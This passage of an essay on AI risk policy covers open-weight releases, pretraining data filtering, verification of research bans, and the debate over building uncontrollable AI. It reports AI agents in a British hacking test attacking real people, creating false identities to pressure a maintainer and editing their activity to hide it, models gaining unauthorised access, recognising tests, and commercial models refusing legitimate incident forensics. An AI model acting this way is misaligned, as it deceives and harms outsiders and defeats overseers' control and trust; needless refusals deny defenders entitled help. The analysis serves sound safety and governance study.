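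The lag is longer for some than for others, though. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A government laboratory can get those more easily than a small hospital or a lone criminal can. So publishing very large models may help defenders and attackers with little money less than the word "open" suggests, at least until someone makes a smaller version.

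The case for open weights is still strong. Independent researchers can examine a model directly, firms can run it without sending private data to another company, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price. Open models also spread power that a few companies would otherwise hold. Oppenheimer worried about a similar concentration of power, on a larger scale, with the bomb.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Commey points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison and that Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models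 refused. A provider could also have solved the problem by giving trusted responders special access. But defenders cannot wait for approval in an emergency, so the provider would have to set up that access beforehand.

The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back and anyone who has them can retrain the model. Developers usually make a model safer by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, but the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, and a little further training can bring it out. An obvious remedy is to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

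### Teaching a model less

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested that remedy by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Before training, software searched the documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and put back those that looked harmless, so the filter removed only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. This two-step filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

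The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They had to discard many questions from a standard test, because a model could score 46 per cent just by choosing the longest answer. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On tests of other subjects, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one.

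Most importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles disabled some rival safeguards, but not filtering. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a rich attacker could mount a much larger one.

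Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the information.

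An attacker who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so O'Brien and colleagues infer that the model would add little. But a beginner may need someone to explain the paper, and the laboratory trials with novices were meant to measure that kind of help. The weakness could be useful for models that a company runs itself. The company could filter the model and then give vetted scientists a version connected to a library of the missing material, as a form of restricted access.

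Later work supports filtering but leaves much uncertain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The method worked better as models grew, but the largest model tested had only about 7 billion parameters. Far larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in a user's question. The paper recommends filtering as one safeguard among several.

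Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether filtering can limit a model's skill at attacking computers without limiting its skill at defending them, since the two overlap so much. It also asks how well filters work in other languages, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text. The HAWK attack suggests that they sometimes can, because Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that nobody had published, which no filter could have removed. Filtering therefore protects much less against a model that can make discoveries than against one that repeats what specialists have written.

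### Restricting the research itself

Some people want to stop researchers from making AI more capable, at least for a time. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes the draft's two main parts. Governments would locate and monitor most of the world's AI chips so that nobody could use them for prohibited training, and they would ban some research and closely monitor other research.

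The draft restricts research because limits on chips would weaken over time. Better algorithms and data let people train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit that is safe today could be too high in a few years. The restrictions would apply mainly to work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and perhaps to chip design. They might also cover methods for training a model on scattered computers, because those methods would make the chips harder to monitor.

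Verification would be difficult. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, which were top-end AI chips when those models came out. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating less likely:

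| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
| Watching declared laboratories | 12 | automated review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Checking how people use known chips | 5 | review of training runs, software that reads what users ask of AI models |
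| Stopping the spread of key tools | 3 | protecting the weights of models that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best in declared laboratories. Many of these ideas have precedents. A US scheme for reporting financial misconduct pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections that no member may refuse, though no country has ever demanded one.

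Inspectors would not need to catch everyone, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of progress would take 10 to 100 years. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it would be far too optimistic if a secret project could use AI systems in place of the missing researchers.

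The measures vary widely in how intrusive they are. Paying whistleblowers restricts hardly anyone, but researchers in declared laboratories might have to accept monitoring software, leave their phones outside and submit papers for approval. Scher also considers undercover stings and lie detectors, though scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening. These burdens would fall on a fairly small group, tens of thousands of people by Scher's estimate. Workers with security clearances already accept some of the same burdens.

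Monitoring what people ask AI models would affect everyone who uses them. Companies already scan users' requests for misuse, but under an agreement they would have to prove to outside inspectors that they scan everything. Scher proposes that software do most of the reading and pass only suspicious cases to people. Even so, a government could easily add political dissent to the list of suspicious topics. Scher acknowledges that states could misuse some of the measures to repress people or block legitimate research. This monitoring would be less intrusive than Bostrom's "freedom tags", but it raises the same fear that despots would abuse it.

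The study deliberately leaves open which research to ban, so it is hard to judge how intrusive a ban would be. The dispute over pathogen research showed that a vague ban can discourage useful work. The danger is greater in AI because learning to direct a system may also help people make it more powerful, as MIRI feared in 2018. A broad ban could therefore stop some of the safety research that a halt is meant to allow time for.

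A narrower approach would concentrate on large training runs. An idea tested on eight chips is not yet a dangerous system, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one. Inspectors could review the code for these runs and look for new methods that might have come from banned research. They would then need to watch a limited number of large computing centres instead of every researcher with a few chips. This follows the distinction between learning and building, and it intrudes on far fewer people. But it would stop working once better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster small enough to hide.

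At present, a secret AI project needs chips and some of the few people who know how to advance the field, and those people may talk. If AI systems could do the research, a project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring researchers would then achieve much less, and a ban would depend mainly on finding the chips and preventing theft of the weights. To keep models from becoming able to do research, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, though this would sacrifice one of the most useful things AI does.

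## Should AI that may escape control be built?

Limits on AI research would sacrifice a lot, so governments could justify them only if the limits prevented something nobody should build. The obvious candidate is an AI system that people can't control. Hardly anyone wants one, but several companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people, and they might produce an uncontrollable system while trying to make a useful one.

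### The argument against building

Being able to build something does not justify exposing other people to grave harm. Applied to AI, that principle leads to the following argument:

1. Developers may soon be able to build AI far more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows a method that would reliably keep such a system under control.
3. If control failed, the harm could be irreversible and fall on everyone.
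4. The people exposed to this danger have not agreed to it.
5. Nobody should therefore build such a system until a reliable method exists and the people at risk have agreed.

The conclusion follows only if developers have no other justification that outweighs the danger, and they offer several.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Engineers shape a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because it supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

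Whatever goal a capable AI system pursued, it could usually achieve more if it had extra resources and nobody could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system much more capable than people to get those resources and prevent people from switching it off. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to escape, so their method of control would have to work the first time they tried it on one that could escape.

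The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a weaker claim. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". When the Center for AI Safety described the statement in a newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still sign, because the only conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus and public support.

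The two demands also differ in what they would stop. The statement would ban one product and does not specify how governments should enforce the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that takes effect much earlier. Like MIRI's draft agreement, it would restrict research and monitor advanced chips, possibly covering anyone with more than eight of the best chips from 2024. As a last resort, they would have countries destroy a data centre that violated the treaty. But they don't want the ban to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky writes that both of them would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

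### How soon developers might succeed

The best public evidence for the first premise is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

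Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

The effect of compounding depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research. The first year's worth takes 12 months, the next takes six, the next three, and the whole endless series fits into two years. But research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If each year's worth of progress also took twice as much work as the last, the two effects would cancel out and progress would stay at its original pace. METR's estimate covers too short a period to show which pattern will hold, and much of its evidence comes from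 tasks with clear answers.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats a slowdown, continued progress at recent rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. So nobody can say that superintelligence is about to arrive. But the argument requires only a serious possibility that it is, and the evidence from Anthropic makes that possibility hard to deny.

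### What happened in a British test

Developers already struggle to keep much weaker systems within limits. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven AI models. To find out what the models could do for a capable attacker, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

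The report counts 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one run in five. The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

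Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it did so to finish the task. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope, which may have encouraged the agent to look outside it. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI could not tell when, or to what extent, the agent had recognized that its targets were real. It later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Training a model to give the right answer about how to behave evidently does not ensure that it will behave that way.

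Anthropic (2026) has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found the first three by scanning about 141,000 test records. The scan missed some tests that had also had internet access, and in one of these the fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for more than half a year. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

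These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control the systems they have now, at least when they remove some of the usual safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a future system would escape permanently. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, and no agent tried to break out of the protected environment that separated it from the institute's systems. Still, the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, which came only because the agent sent data through a network that hides where traffic comes from. A more capable agent might have chosen a less conspicuous route.

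### Who has agreed to the risk

Yudkowsky writes that, as far as he and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a chance of a cure, or asked the families. Opinion polls come closest to an answer. In one, quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5 per cent supported the present course of fast, unregulated development.

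Societies could change the rules for the car and the internet later, which weakens the reply a defender of the companies might make, that nobody voted on those either. An elected government might accept a risk on its citizens' behalf, but it has no authority to accept it for the rest of the world. The US government has not set firm terms even at home. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

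### "Careful developers should lead"

Many developers accept much of this argument and build anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety.

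The case for a careful developer building such AI is a serious one. If someone is going to build very powerful AI soon, it matters whether they test it thoroughly and delay its release when the tests go badly. A company with leading models can also study dangers that don't appear in weaker ones, and governments are more likely to listen to it. A careful developer that drops out gives up these advantages and may not slow the others much.

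But a new company adds a competitor, which may make the others hurry, whereas George would have taken a rival's place by accepting the job at the weapons laboratory. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company wins the race and 30 per cent if a careless one does. A careful company that joins careless rivals with an even chance of winning cuts the risk from 30 to 25 per cent. If the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this adds six points to both figures, the risk becomes 31 per cent, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a developer's confidence that its presence helps deserves some suspicion, especially when its income depends on that conclusion.

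Critics made a similar complaint on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also says that Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Soares, who wants to halt the race, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of accelerating AI.

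The statement is better evidence that its signatories distrust Anthropic than that the company's models are dangerous. It reports no new test of those models and does not claim that Anthropic's rivals are safer. It singles Anthropic out because of how the company presents itself. A few signatories also work for companies that build or distribute AI. But the point about pausing is serious, because a careful company's lead reduces the danger only if the company is willing to give up some of that lead to be cautious.

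Amodei's essay partly meets this criticism. He writes that he is now convinced that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. METR was studying Anthropic's acceleration when he published the essay. A company can ask for a limit on everyone and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself, just as a country can propose disarmament while keeping its weapons. Outsiders then have to judge the company by how hard it works for the limit.

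Yudkowsky and Soares further object that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it first, however sincere and careful the leader is. An AI system that escapes an American or Chinese company would not serve the interests of that company's country. Leading the race can therefore justify building only systems that the leader can control.

### Lives lost by waiting

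Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. Anyone who delays such progress should count the people who die in the meantime, even if nobody can name them.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, 400 times as many, so delaying superintelligence by a year saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 400. On these numbers, someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent should be willing to wait up to 40 years for a method that removes it completely. Someone who puts it at one in 1,000 shouldn't wait even one year, unless they also count future generations, who would never live if humanity died out.

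Yudkowsky replies that rushing would not save the sick, because superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. He says building now and never building are not the only options. Biomedical research can continue in the meantime, and specialised AI can speed it up. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

Brain preservation offers the dying very little, because nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. The point about specialised AI is much better. If a system that only designs drugs could deliver half the cures, waiting for superintelligence would delay only the other half. Amodei could answer that general systems will find many cures that specialised ones miss, and he may be right. Either way, patients who want superintelligence for its cures cannot accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

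### Training as experiment and construction

Some people think nobody can learn to control advanced AI without building it. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that developers should release steadily more powerful systems and learn from each one. Engineers made aircraft safe in a similar way, by investigating crashes that no theory had predicted. Theory alone has a poor record in AI, as the failure of MIRI's private research suggests. AISI could not have discovered the behaviour of Mythos 5 before the model was built.

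Biologists can expose immune cells to mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium. AI researchers have fewer ways to learn about a system without building it. They can often predict how training with more computing power will improve a model's average performance, but not which abilities it will gain or how it will behave when it works alone for days. Small experiments can mislead, as Scher points out, so researchers have to train the large model to find out. If it turns out to be dangerous, they will already have created a file that someone could steal or run.

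Before letting employees use its Mythos Preview model widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of how well the model followed people's intentions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during internal use that the company was monitoring. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them continuously and requiring new permission at intervals. That would catch more problems, but it also means people learn what a system does partly by letting it act.

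Hans Jonas's objection to experiments that affect the outside world therefore applies to AI too. Developers can reduce the danger by testing a model at several points during training, increasing its size in small steps, and keeping it off the internet. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case in its hacking tests, and says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

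Building in steps works as long as people can survive the mistakes and the lessons still apply to the next system. Both were true for aircraft engineers. With AI, nobody knows which step will produce a system able to escape. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. AISI's follow-up found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested, so they may be safer or just better at recognising a test.

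The argument for learning in steps is good, but it supports taking the steps slowly. If developers need a year to understand a model's failures but replace it after six months, they build the next one before they have learned from the last. They would also need to decide beforehand which result would make them stop, as Joseph Rotblat's experience with the atomic bomb suggests.

### "The danger is overstated"

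Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the question is so urgent, because they expect AI to change the world gradually. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades. A new model can appear overnight, but hospitals, courts and factories adopt technology slowly, especially where errors are dangerous, which gives people time to notice and fix problems.

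They also distinguish capability from power. A system may reason extremely well and still have no money, legal authority or access to machinery unless someone provides them. People usually grant such access only after a system has proved reliable in less important work, so one that badly misread its instructions would probably fail at something minor long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

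Control also doesn't depend entirely on giving a model the right aims. Companies already manage employees and software they don't fully trust, by auditing their work, limiting their access and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can extend these methods to AI, with help from other AI systems. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and fear that drastic measures to prevent it would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

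Both sides can find support in AISI's July test. A sceptical maintainer and ordinary security monitoring stopped the attack, and AISI's remedies, such as tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But slow adoption protected nobody, because the models attacked while they were still being tested, before they had reached a hospital or a factory. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than anyone else does, and METR's findings suggest that acceleration would begin inside those companies. A system with internet access can acquire some power for itself, for example by creating accounts and persuading people to run its code.

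The deepest disagreement is about how well ordinary safeguards would work against an AI much more capable than the safeguards' designers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any AI will gain such a large advantage, partly because people will have AI tools of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares think one will, and that safeguards tested on weaker systems will then fail together. No experiment has settled this. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, but these are guesses, and people who have thought about the same evidence for years still disagree widely.

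Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt the near certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they do not show that the danger is small enough to ignore. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. As with dangerous biological methods, it is safer to act early with measures that governments can later relax.

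### How far the comparison with mirror life goes

Scientists have largely stopped trying to make mirror bacteria. People who want to stop superintelligence would find similar restraint harder to achieve, because the two cases differ.

| | Mirror bacteria | AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Serious enough for most specialists to oppose building, though some think it exaggerated | Estimates range from negligible to near certain |
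| Benefit | Modest, because mirror molecules could supply most of it | Possibly enormous if control holds |
| Threshold | A living cell that divides, or an earlier step such as a mirror ribosome | None that experts agree on |
| Distance | Perhaps ten to 30 years | Unknown, possibly short |
| Commercial interest | Almost none in the organism itself | Very large |

The difference in benefits is smaller than it looks, because cures and economic growth would come from AI that does what people want, and there is no assurance that a system beyond control would do so. Controllable AI is thus comparable to mirror molecules, and uncontrollable AI to the mirror bacterium. If developers could reliably tell the two kinds of AI apart, nearly everyone would agree to build the controllable kind and ban the other.

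The lack of a clear threshold for when an AI system becomes uncontrollable matters most because a developer might train such a system while believing it was controllable. A biologist, by contrast, could not make a mirror ribosome unknowingly. Whether people can control a system also depends on things outside it, such as its access to the internet and how closely they watch it.

Governments could draw a line at a certain amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, or at what a system can do, which is more closely related but hard to judge. Anthropic's policy illustrates the difficulty. It sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly when capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November 2026, the company told investors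 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra replied within days that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Devaraj and colleagues wanted stopping points in mirror-life research that people could easily recognise. Anthropic's threshold is not easy to recognise, even for Anthropic, which wrote it and holds the best data. An outside body would find the threshold even harder to apply, particularly to a company that disputed the result.

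With no clear line, the burden of proof matters more. It could fall on the builders, as with mirror bacteria. Before each large increase in capability, developers would have to show that they could still monitor, correct and stop the system. Uncertainty would then count against those who chose to create the risk. This would be less drastic than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, since it would allow many useful systems, but stricter than current practice in the United States, where companies largely judge their own safety.

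The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved some way in this direction. On 30 November 2026 he warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

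- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Taken literally, the first guardrail would rule out any system that people could not stop. But Burnham has not proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the announcement does not say what a developer must prove before training a more capable model, or who could refuse permission. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards apply only when a company releases a model, they will come too late to prevent the kind of failure AISI discovered in July, when the models were still being tested.
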